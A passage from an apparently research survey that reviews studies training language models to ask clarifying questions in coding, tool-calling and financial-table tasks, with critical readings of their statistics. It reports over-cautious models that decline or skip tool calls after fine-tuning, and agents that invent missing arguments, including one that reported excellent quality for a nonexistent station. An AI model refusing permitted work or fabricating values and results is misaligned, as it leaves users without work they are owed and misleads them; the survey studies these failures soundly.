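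The second result shows little about the effect of the training, because the full system answered after a clarifying question and a simulated reply, while the comparison system had to answer the vague request without either. An untuned model that asked questions might have improved the answers nearly as much. The researchers also wrote the test requests with the same prompt template as the training data. They checked that all the test requests were vague, so the studies couldn't measure how often the model asks unnecessary questions about clear requests.

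The classifier was right 73% of the time in cross-validation. Darji and Lutellier consider this acceptable because a needless question is only a small burden. That is hard to reconcile with their own timings, since the tuned model took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions on a free cloud GPU. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but the user would still have to read and answer the questions.

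They had first tried to train on real discussions from the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, but this data was so noisy that the model did worse.

### Coding agents and vague bug reports

A GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) can lack an error message, steps to reproduce the bug, a software version and a description of the correct behavior all at once, whereas short exercises usually have one or two gaps. The agent can find some of this information in the code, so it should ask only for the rest. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in *Ambig-SWE* that models struggle to distinguish well-specified issues from underspecified ones, although interaction improved performance on the underspecified ones by up to 74%.

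Having a separate agent decide whether to ask can help without training. *Ask or Assume* tests this on underspecified versions of issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues with tests that check the fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a system in which one agent looks for missing information and another writes the code solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

*Asking What Matters* trains CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads an issue and writes all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. After the first training stage, SFT on 3,000 synthetic examples, the model often asked about details already in the issue and reused the same generic questions for different issues.

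The researchers then used GRPO on another 1,000 issues, with a reward that is the average of four scores:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share of questions that aren't too similar to each other or to questions about other issues.
- **Answerability:** the share of questions that the full, original issue answers.
- **Relevance:** how much the kind of information requested usually helps the coding agent.

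A set of questions that fails one check gets no reward, whatever it would have scored on later checks. The full issue also contains the answer to every redundant question, so without this order a model could score highly on answerability by asking about things the user had just written.

To set the relevance weights, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had the coding agent attempt 700 shortened issues without asking questions, then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure got the highest weight, 0.34, and links to outside sources the lowest, 0.065. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. They argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the most useful, but the paper is inconsistent about which information that is. In the text, expected behavior is the most common omission, missing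 from 65% of the vaguest issues, while in the table of categories that 65% is listed for error information.

The table shows how many of 250 shortened issues the coding agent solved when different models asked the questions. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full issue.

| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 22.4% | – | – |
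| Qwen3 8B after SFT | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| No one, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | – | – |

SFT recovered only about 9% of the performance the agent lost when the issues were shortened, while CLARITI recovered 75%. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 was three issues, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for a screenshot, an example that reproduces the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, how the spaces were represented in an intermediate file, which most people reporting such a bug wouldn't know.

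The drop without the answerability reward is harder to explain. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and make it perform worse, but the number of these questions can't account for the drop. Judging by the scores, CLARITI asked roughly 1.9 unanswerable questions per issue, slightly more than the 1.6 from the version without the reward, yet it solved 31 more issues. GPT-5 asked more than three per issue and did nearly as well as CLARITI. Evidently, either the reward improved the questions in some other way or the two training runs differed by chance.

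### Clear issues as well as vague ones

All 250 test issues were missing information, so the experiment with CLARITI can't show whether the model bothers people who write complete reports with needless questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both complete and incomplete reports in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model, which later served as CLARITI's coding agent, to both ask questions and do the coding work. To reduce computation, they limited the coding task in training to finding the functions that need changing.

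The reward depends on success on the task and on how much effort the agent's questions demand from a simulated user who has the precise version of the request. The agent gains 0.05 if that version answers all its questions. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read documentation or investigate the code. A further reward depends on whether the agent follows users' preferences, such as wanting all questions at the start.

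Before training, the agent asked for clarification on half of the vague requests. After training, it did so on all of them, and still rarely asked about precise ones. Only about one in thirteen training prompts was precise, so the agent didn't need many precise examples to learn the difference. This would be easier to learn if the rewritten prompts differed obviously in style from the originals.

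The agent's score for finding the right functions from vague prompts rose from 38.6 to 56.3. A version rewarded only for the task scored 56.8, so the other rewards did not improve the score. But with all the rewards, 76% of the agent's sessions demanded little effort from the user, compared with 42% with the task reward alone. Without a penalty for difficult questions, the agent increasingly asked the user to do its work.

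Some of the skill carried over to fixing the bugs. The agent fixed about 36% of 100 vague issues, up from 29%. On the original, precise issues, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%, so a developer who writes careful reports would be slightly worse off.

In a study with 33 programmers, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79% of them. They rated it 3.75 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. It resolved 71% of the problems and the untrained version resolved 70%, so people seem to have liked working with it more without getting much more done. Some still complained that the agent asked generic or excessive questions, or that it went in circles when they didn't have the details it requested.

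## Tool-using agents that ask for missing arguments

Missing information is easier to identify in a tool call than in a bug report, which can be incomplete in dozens of ways and has no standard list of everything it should contain. Each tool comes with a specification that lists the values it needs. To book a flight or search a database, a language model reads the specification and writes a call with the tool's name and a value, or argument, for each parameter. If the conversation doesn't supply a required argument, the model should usually ask the user for it.

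### Checking a request against a specification

Here is a simplified specification for an imaginary flight-booking tool:

```
book_flight
  origin        text      required
  destination   text      required
  date          date      required
  refundable    yes/no    optional, default "no"
```

Suppose a user who has mentioned living in Oslo writes "Book me a flight to Lisbon". Of the required parameters, the destination is stated, the origin is probably Oslo, and the date is missing.

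| Parameter | State | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| destination | Present in the request | Use "Lisbon" |
| origin | Inferable from the conversation | Use "Oslo" |
| date | Absent | Ask when the user wants to fly |

A model that guesses might write this call:

```
book_flight(origin="Oslo", destination="Lisbon", date="2026-12-12")
```

Booking software returns an error if the model leaves the date blank, but issues a ticket if the model invents one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system for analyzing factory data. The model searched for faults at "BOND-1", a station that didn't exist, found none, and reported that the bonding station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test of 72 calls where the model could write anything in the identifier fields, it made up 43% of the identifiers.

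Specifications also make training data easier to label. If researchers remove the date from a complete request, they know from the specification that the tool can't run without it. They can also look for invented arguments by tracing each value back to its source. *CAST* (2026) uses a judging model that marks an argument as hallucinated unless it comes from a user's message or a tool's output. A rule this strict could penalize sensible inferences, such as turning "Oslo" into the airport code OSL.

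The usual test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments. Its first two versions used single requests, and the third added longer conversations (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Function Calling*). BFCL also has an "irrelevance" category of requests that none of the tools can handle. A model passes these if it makes no call, so a useful question gets the same credit as a made-up answer.

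### When2Call: call, ask, decline or answer

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking for more information, saying that it can't help, and answering directly. Every request in the test needs a tool, for example to get live data or search a database, so a direct answer is always wrong.

The researchers started with human-written BFCL requests paired with correct calls. To make a request that needs clarification, they picked one required parameter and had the language model Mixtral 8x22B rewrite the request without that parameter's value and write a question asking for it. The instructions ruled out phrases like "a specific date", which would have revealed that a value was missing. The researchers used only tools with at least two required parameters, so that the rewritten request would still contain some detail.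 They checked 50 of these requests by hand and found none that still included the removed value.

The test has 1,062 requests with a missing argument, 1,295 complete requests and 1,295 that the available tools can't handle. The model chooses among four prepared replies rather than writing its own. The researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each reply, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice.

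When2Call trained Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in three ways. The baseline was SFT on existing tool-calling data. The second version added examples made with the When2Call recipe from a separate collection of requests. The third applied reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a variant of DPO, to the baseline. In half of the RPO pairs, the preferred response is the correct kind and the rejected response is one of the three wrong kinds. In the other half, the preferred response is a correct call and the rejected response is a damaged copy of it, for example one without a required argument.

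| 8-billion-parameter model | Baseline | When2Call SFT | When2Call RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, choosing between prepared replies | 31.9 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| F1, writing replies for GPT-4 Turbo to classify | 34.8 | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Calls a tool when none was offered | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Correct ordinary calls on BFCL | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Makes no call on BFCL irrelevance | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |

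SFT made the 8-billion-parameter model too cautious about calling tools, and its accuracy on ordinary calls fell by almost five points. This happened even with two examples of tool calling in the training mix for every example of asking or declining, the ratio that worked best in the researchers' experiments. RPO brought the model back to its original accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.7% after SFT and recovered only to 54.0% after RPO.

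Half of the RPO pairs specifically trained the model to write correct calls, so the comparison doesn't show that the preference objective caused the recovery. SFT with as many extra examples of correct calls might also have helped.

The two F1 rows aren't directly comparable either. The first averages four F1 scores, one for each kind of response. Direct answers are never correct, so their F1 is always zero, and even a nearly perfect model would score about 75. The second row seems to leave direct answers out, because GPT-4o's F1 and accuracy on that test are both 61.3, which a four-way average couldn't produce. Leaving them out of the first row too would raise its scores to 42.5, 65.9 and 69.9. Ross and colleagues conclude that having models choose between prepared replies sometimes underestimates the trained models, but with direct answers left out of both rows, this method gives those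 models higher scores than the judge does.

### Preference training improved declining more than asking

The F1 scores combine several skills. The number of times the model chose each response shows which of them improved.

| Request and response | Baseline | When2Call SFT | When2Call RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument missing, model asks | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Argument missing, model calls anyway | 69% | 27% | 24% |
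| Complete request, model calls | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Complete request, model asks | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| No suitable tool, model declines | 17% | 40% | 66% |

SFT and RPO both made the model much more likely to ask for a missing argument, but RPO did slightly worse at this than SFT. The RPO model had a higher F1 because it declined more often when no tool was suitable, but it also declined 10% of the requests that needed a question.

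The over-caution also looks worse here than on BFCL. After RPO, the model chose to call a tool for only 77% of complete requests, possibly because Mixtral wrote the replies in both the training data and the test. Training on Mixtral's replies makes its way of asking or declining more probable, which affects a test of prepared replies more than one where the model writes its own. BFCL is therefore probably the better guide to how often the trained model would call a tool in practice.

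Models without this fine-tuning varied widely on requests with a missing argument. Llama 3.1 70B called the tool anyway 95% of the time, inventing the missing value. Qwen 2.5 asked for the argument 60% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 64% at 72 billion, so a tenfold increase in size made little difference.

### The same conversations, with and without a worse example

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, provide a better comparison of the two objectives, because they trained one model on the better half of each pair and another on both halves. GPT-4 Turbo turned complete requests into incomplete ones and wrote the conversations that recover the missing arguments. The researchers then matched each request with a right and a wrong way of handling it:

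- For a complete request, an immediate call is better than a conversation that asks for the arguments.
- For an incomplete request, the conversation is better than an immediate call.
- If no suitable tool is available, declining is better than making a call.

They also adjusted the DPO loss, because the number of turns otherwise affects how much each pair contributes to training. The better conversation is always longer when the model needs to ask and always shorter when it needs to decline. The full method gives the turns in each conversation weights that add up to one, and requires a larger gap between the better and worse conversations.

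The table shows scores out of 1 for a Llama 3 8B model on a Korean benchmark.

| Training | Correct call | Asks for missing arguments | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on existing data | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| Further SFT on the better conversations | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| Plain DPO on the pairs | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Full DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |

SFT and plain DPO taught the model to ask for missing arguments equally well, but SFT nearly halved its score for making correct tool calls. Almost half of the training conversations had complete requests, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain the drop. Jung and colleagues suggest that SFT didn't teach the model how a request that needs a question differs from one that doesn't. DPO also compares the model with a frozen copy of itself during training, which may have helped it keep its existing skills.

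The benefit of the adjusted loss is less certain. The scores are all consistent with 36 test requests for asking and 70 for calling, so the rise in the asking score from 0.806 to 0.917 would be a difference of four requests. The researchers ran each experiment once, and another table in the paper gives what should be the same model an asking score of 0.778. The fall in the calling score from 0.843 to 0.457, however, would be a difference of 27 requests, which is very unlikely to be chance.

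Preference training also depended on the SFT before it. When the researchers applied DiaTool-DPO to their own 8-billion-parameter model without SFT, the model scored 0.833 for asking for missing arguments but only 0.314 for correct tool calls.

### AskToAct: removing several arguments at once

When2Call drops one argument from a request for one tool. Real tasks may need several tools, each with its own missing arguments. *ASKTOACT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts with multi-step tasks whose correct tool calls are known and removes arguments at four levels.

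| Arguments removed | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| None | 296 |
| One, from one call | 1,008 |
| Several, from one call | 488 |
| Several, from different calls | 1,892 |

GPT-4 rewrites each request by deleting an argument's value or replacing it with vaguer wording. For example, a request to buy a wireless mouse from a shop called HomeComforts becomes a request to buy one from "an online marketplace". A filter discards rewrites whose new wording is too close in meaning to the original value.

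GPT-4 then divides the task into steps and writes a question for each missing argument, and a program assembles the conversation from templates:

1. The assistant lists the calls that the task needs.
2. For each parameter, it states the value or writes that the parameter "lacks a clear value".
3. It asks for the missing arguments one at a time, and the simulated user replies with the original values.
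4. It writes out all the calls.

The second step makes the model compare the request with the specification before it asks anything, but it also makes the reply long. Only 8% of the requests are complete, so the model is trained on few examples of calling the tools without asking first.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the requests about everyday tasks and held some back for testing. In the table, "recovered" is the share of missing details that the model obtained, and "efficiency" is roughly the share of its questions that yielded one. The last column is an F1 score for getting the tool, parameter and value all correct.

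| Model | Recovered | Efficiency | Correct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 80.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 |
| AskToAct | 83.8 | 70.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 80.5 | 43.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 95.0 | 70.2 | 84.0 |

Training mainly taught Llama 2 which questions to leave out. The untrained model already recovered 80% of the missing details because it asked so many questions, and training raised that only to 84%. But efficiency, the number of details recovered per question, rose from 21.6% to 70.7%. For a request with three missing details, this means asking three or four questions instead of about eleven.

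It may also have learned the test's rule of asking one question at a time. The simulated user refuses to reply if the model asks two at once, so a model that combines questions wastes turns. This could have lowered the score of Mistral-Interact, a baseline that recovered only 55.3% of the missing details.

Before training, Llama 2 wrote out a final set of calls for only 33% of requests, compared with 98% afterwards, so much of the large rise in correct arguments came from finishing the task in the required format. Qwen2.5 7B got almost the same score without training.

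### Tools the model had not seen

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on calls to AI models and multimedia software, which were not in the training data. The simulated users in this test had different personalities, and some were curt or irritable.

| Model and tools | Recovered | Efficiency | Correct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskToAct, familiar tools | 79.5 | 68.5 | 73.4 |
| AskToAct, unseen tools | 66.9 | 41.8 | 52.6 |
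| GPT-4o, the everyday tools | 85.5 | 65.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, the other tools | 61.3 | 47.1 | 66.0 |

GPT-4o had no AskToAct training, so its lower scores on the second set suggest that this set is harder for any model. AskToAct recovered a larger share of the missing details there than GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the skill isn't limited to tools it had trained on. But its efficiency fell by 27 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o, so some of its skill at avoiding needless questions apparently depended on knowing the tools.

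### Training on mistakes without imitating them

The researchers added a mistake and a correction to 1,565 of the conversations. In one, a user asks to video call a colleague but doesn't give a phone number. The assistant asks what resolution the call should have, apologizes because the tool doesn't need a resolution, and asks for the phone number.

Ordinary SFT would train the model to make the mistake as well as correct it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the mistakes out of the loss, which for one conversation becomes

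$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *m* is 0 for tokens inside the mistake and 1 for the other tokens the model has to predict. The mistake still appears in the text before the correction, so the model learns what to write after a bad question, while nothing directly raises the probability of asking one.

They tested models trained with and without these mistakes on 100 requests. The first four rows show the share of the model's turns that contained each fault, and the last row shows the share of missing details that the model never obtained.

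| Fault | Untrained | Ordinary conversations | With corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something the request already gives | 25.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Asks an imprecise question | 22.3% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Asks an irrelevant question | 16.5% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Repeats an earlier question | 19.9% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Leaves a detail missing | 36.7% | 34.3% | 26.8% |

Training on ordinary conversations greatly reduced the bad questions but hardly changed how many details the model missed. Adding the corrected mistakes to the training data reduced the missed details but doubled the share of imprecise questions. Assuming no turn had more than one fault, the share of faulty turns rose from about 38% to 45%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to extra turns in which the model corrects itself. They consider the trade-off worthwhile, and it probably is when a missing argument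 would make the tool fail.

### Reinforcement learning on the decision to ask

In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the same decisions, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on When2Call's training requests. They found that ordinary GRPO, which rewarded the model for correct decisions, also made it more confident in its wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%.

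Their method, TRUST, therefore takes the model's confidence into account. It compares the perplexity of the right decision (how hard the model finds it to predict) with that of a wrong one. If *m* is the wrong decision's perplexity minus the right one's, TRUST multiplies the reward for the decision by

$$c = \sigma\left(\frac{m}{0.1}\right)$$

The value of *c* is 0.5 when the two perplexities are equal, 0.73 when the wrong decision's perplexity is higher by 0.1, and 0.27 when it is lower by 0.1. The model therefore gains most when it makes the right decision and also assigns that decision the lower perplexity.

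| Training | Right decision on When2Call | Calls a tool when none was offered | Answers directly when it shouldn't | BFCL conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 52.0 |
| GRPO | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 22.8 |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 49.6 |

Ordinary GRPO almost stopped the model from calling tools that weren't there, but it also made the model answer directly more often and cut its score on longer BFCL conversations by more than half. TRUST avoided most of that damage. The comparison doesn't show how much better the model became at asking for missing arguments, because the accuracy combines asking, calling and declining. The reward also treats asking and declining as similar, so a model that declines when it should ask still gets two-thirds of the reward for its decision.

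In a long task, the model also has to keep track of which arguments it already has. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents to make bookings with users whose replies sometimes arrived with sentences missing. Telling the agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask about five times as often after a gap, but barely changed how many bookings they completed. The agents marked as missing about half of the details they had already received, so many of the extra questions were probably about the wrong details.

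Bao and colleagues have the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what the latest tool calls returned. They use the notes to find points in different attempts where the agent knew the same details and faced the same next step, then compare how those attempts turned out. They don't reward the agent for an accurate note. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, whether the agent asks for a missing date or repeats a failed search.

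With 40% of the user's sentences missing, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of bookings after this training, compared with 72.0% after ordinary GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 81.5% after this training and 74.8% after GRPO. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the smaller model's gain could easily be due to chance. The new method also began with a short SFT stage that GRPO didn't have, though another method with the same stage did much worse than both the new method and GRPO.

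### Letting code find the gap

If a specification lists the required parameters, an ordinary program can check whether any are blank, but a language model tends to fill them in before the check runs. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, avoid this by never letting the model write an argument. A program collects possible values from the request and the specification, and the model chooses one of them or "not specified". If a required value is missing, the program asks for it with a fixed template that contains the parameter's name and description.

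The tests covered 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research and used six published models without further training. On 174 requests that lacked a required value, the proposed agents chose the right tool, filled in the values they had and reported the missing one in 86% to 94% of cases. Ordinary language-model agents did all three in at most 5.7% of cases, and some invented the missing value in up to 62.1%.

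The comparison puts the ordinary agents at a disadvantage because they received the request as their only message, with no instruction to ask about missing values. Many of them replied without making a call, which generally counted as a failure, though some of those replies may have been reasonable questions. Invented values are still a problem, since even the best of these agents made one up for 27.6% of the incomplete requests.

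Fine-tuning may be unnecessary when a request lacks only a simple argument, such as a date, because a template can ask for it. Training is more useful when the user replies in an unexpected way, when one sensible question should cover several missing arguments, or when the tool's specification is a poor guide to what the user cares about.

### What the specification doesn't cover

An optional parameter can matter a great deal to the user. The flight tool books a non-refundable ticket unless the model specifies otherwise. This can be expensive for a user who needed a refundable one, so asking may be worthwhile even if most users would be happy with the default. But a model trained on When2Call's recipe has no examples that teach it to ask here, because no required argument is missing.

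Leaving optional parameters at their defaults is still safer than guessing. In Tzanis and Klontzas's tests, most of the values that ordinary agents invented were for settings the user had never mentioned, such as file paths and options for training a model. Their system keeps the default unless the model is at least 70% confident that the request gives a value. This prevents invented settings, but doesn't help users who need a different value.

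The agent can also look up some required values. If a user writes "Move my flight to Friday", the tool may need a booking number that the user doesn't remember but the agent can find in the user's account. Asking for the number would be over-asking, even though the argument is required and missing. When2Call can't test this, because its only options are to make the call, ask, decline or answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AskToAct doesn't cover values that come from earlier tool results. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) accounts for these results in its training data. A model drops arguments from a request and writes the question and reply that recover them, but its instructions exclude information that the tools' output can supply.

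An argument can be present but ambiguous, as when a user names a contact and the address book has two people with that name. An agent can also fill a missing argument with a value that the user gave for something else. Each of Tzanis and Klontzas's agents did this in two to six of the 174 incomplete requests. A check that only traces values to their source would accept these errors, because the values do appear in the request.

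Training data based on specifications can even teach a model not to ask about these cases. In one AskToAct conversation, a user planning a trip to New York needs to renew a passport and wants to find a "nearby" passport office. The data labels a search for the nearest office "in my location" as correct, though that could mean near the user's home or near where they will stay in New York. Because the parameter has a value, the conversation treats a question about the user's location as a mistake, followed by an apology.

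## Whether the final answer improves after the user replies

A model can ask for clarification at the right moment and still give the wrong answer. For example, a user who means Alan Bean might ask, "When did he land on the moon?" The model has to decide to ask for clarification, ask which astronaut the user means rather than which time zone to use, and then answer 19 November 1969 when the user replies "Alan Bean".

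### How the three success rates multiply

Suppose the model asks about a share *a* of ambiguous requests, a share *r* of its questions draw out the missing information, and it answers correctly after a share *u* of those replies. When it doesn't ask, a share *g* of its guesses are right. If a badly chosen question always leads to a wrong answer, the share of ambiguous requests that end well is

$$P = a\,r\,u + (1-a)\,g$$

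The table starts from a made-up model and perfects one ability at a time.

| Model | *a* | *r* | *u* | Right answers if no guess is right | Right answers if 60% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 28% | 58% |
| Always asks | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% | 56% |
| Always asks the right question | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 35% | 65% |
| Always uses the reply correctly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 40% | 70% |

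If guesses are never right, learning to ask every time doubles the share of right answers. If 60% of guesses are right, it lowers that share slightly, because *r* × *u* is only 0.56. Even before counting the user's time, asking more often helps only when *r* × *u* is greater than *g*. This may be why ClarifyCoder asked more questions than the untrained model but wrote fewer correct programs.

### Where two fine-tuned models went wrong

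*Clarification Is Not Enough*, by Jinyan Su and Jennifer Healey, separates the decision to ask from what the model does after the user replies. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC's conversations about financial tables. In one, a user who has been comparing 2018 with 2019 asks "What is the percentage change in net sales in that period?" The model should ask which product category the user means. When the user replies "Frozen Kefir", the model has to use the two years from earlier in the conversation, find sales of 1,434 and 1,617 in the table, and calculate a rise of 12.76%.

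GPT-4o plays the user and compares the model's question with the one in the dataset. If the two questions mean the same thing, GPT-4o gives the dataset's reply; otherwise it replies only "irrelevant". GPT-4o also judges the final answers.

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Right after asking | Right on all ambiguous turns | Right on clear turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 31.9% |
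| Llama, SFT | 68.1% | 28.4% | 19.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, SFT | 71.3% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 35.4% |

On ambiguous turns, an answer counts only if the model asked for clarification first. The untrained models may have guessed some answers correctly, but those guesses wouldn't count, so the table doesn't show how much better asking was than guessing.

The models learned to ask for clarification, but most of their final answers were still wrong. The scores are consistent with a test set of 320 ambiguous turns, where Llama asked for clarification on 218 and then answered 62 of those correctly. If it had asked on all 320, at the same success rate it would have answered only 91 correctly.

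Su and Healey conclude that the critical gap is in interpreting the user's reply. Their results don't quite show this, because a model that asks the wrong question gets no useful reply to interpret. They acknowledge that this happens but don't report how often.

The clear turns suggest another explanation. When Llama answered a clear question directly, it was right only 38% of the time, so it often struggled with the tables and arithmetic even when no information was missing. If three-quarters of its clarifying questions matched the expected ones, and it then did as well as on clear questions, it would score 28%, its actual score. Llama could therefore score this low without having any special difficulty with replies. The same would be true of Qwen if about half its questions matched.

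Another experiment gives stronger evidence that deciding to ask isn't the main obstacle. GPT-4o added a sentence to each assistant turn in the training data, giving the reason for asking or answering. When Llama was trained on this data and also received such reasons during the test, it asked on 96% of ambiguous turns but answered only 13% of those correctly. Without reasons in the test, the same model got 25% of all turns right, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original conversations.

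### Adding more clarifying turns

Su and Healey also had GPT-4o extend the training conversations. Each added clarification contained an ambiguous question, a clarifying question, the user's reply and a final answer, which gave the models more training examples of using replies. With clarifications making up 70% of the added turns, one extra turn per conversation raised Llama's overall accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% and Qwen's from 31.1% to 33.6%. Nine extra turns raised accuracy only to 40.2% for Llama and 35.0% for Qwen.

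They then fixed the number of added turns at three and varied the share that were clarifications.

| Share of clarifications | Llama asks when ambiguous | Llama right overall | Qwen asks when ambiguous | Qwen right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.3% | 38.5% | 75.0% | 33.2% |
| 0.3 | 79.7% | 37.6% | 70.0% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 77.2% | 40.7% | 75.6% | 34.2% |
| 0.7 | 78.1% | 38.5% | 71.9% | 34.7% |
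| 0.9 | 75.6% | 38.9% | 79.4% | 33.5% |

Neither asking nor accuracy shows a strong trend. Llama chose correctly between asking and answering 94.2% of the time at a share of 0.1 and 93.9% at 0.5. (An earlier section wrongly described these two figures as results for a tenth and a half of the training data.)

Training on nine times as many clarifications didn't make the models ask more. The share of "ask" examples matters most when a model can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, and these models evidently could, since they asked about only 1% to 3% of clear turns.

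Which model wrote the added turns made little difference to the answers either. With Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro or o3 writing them, Llama's overall accuracy stayed between 35.8% and 37.2%, and Qwen's between 32.5% and 34.0%. Llama's rate of asking varied more, from 70% with Gemini Pro's turns to 81% with Gemini Flash's, but it answered correctly after asking 29% to 31% of the time.

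### Details that arrive over several turns

To test separately how well a model uses replies, researchers can give it the same information in one message and over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that Laban and colleagues found an average performance drop of 39% across six tasks when users revealed a complete instruction gradually. Their control gave the model all the pieces in a single message. Any loss there comes from the rewording, and any further loss comes from spreading the pieces over several turns. Su and Healey would have benefited from the same control, with the ambiguous question and the user's reply in one message.

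Part of the difficulty comes from what the model has already written. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that performance on math problems partly recovers when researchers remove the model's earlier replies from the conversation. In some cases, the model had invented a detail in one turn and relied on it later. A model that asks before attempting an answer might avoid some of these errors.

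Fine-tuning can also teach models to use information that arrives late, though standard clarification data may not teach this well. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy that models lost when information arrived over several turns, mainly on school mathematics problems. Only the smallest model got worse at problems given in a single message.

### Training on tidy replies

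Simulated users usually reply in complete sentences and stay on the subject. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested an agent trained only with such users. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on successful conversations in which GPT-4.1 mini made restaurant, hotel, taxi and train bookings for a cooperative simulated user.

The next test used more difficult simulated users. Some sent messages like "Book train, 2" or broke off at "I want to res". Others asked for services that the tools don't offer, such as a window seat on a train. When a message broke off, the simulator sent the missing details later, so the agent always had a chance to finish the booking. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

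| Simulated user | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen, trained with cooperative users | Qwen, trained with difficult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 89.3 | 61.2 | 85.7 |
| Goes off topic | 89.3 | 83.1 | 87.4 |
| Impatient | 90.7 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Sends incomplete messages | 88.2 | 73.0 | 78.4 |

With cooperative users, the small model did almost as well as the model it had learned from. It fell 15 points behind when users sent incomplete messages and 28 points behind when services were unavailable. The small model had learned to complete bookings when the conversation went smoothly, but not to recover from these problems. When messages were incomplete, it invented parameters for its tools, and when services were unavailable, it repeatedly looked up the same documentation.

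The last column shows results for a model trained on equal shares of the four difficult behaviors. It improved with every kind of user, and giving incomplete messages a larger share of the data raised that score further, to 82.3%. But these tests used the same simulated behaviors as the training, so they don't show how the model would perform with real people. The score also covers the whole booking, so it doesn't separate asking for clarification from using the reply.

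In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user in a customer-service benchmark with 451 people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and tended to give fewer details at the start. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were about twice as likely as people to include polite phrases in a message.

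Gains from training with unrealistic simulated users can disappear with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different user simulators, and 283 people compared the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a language model role-playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

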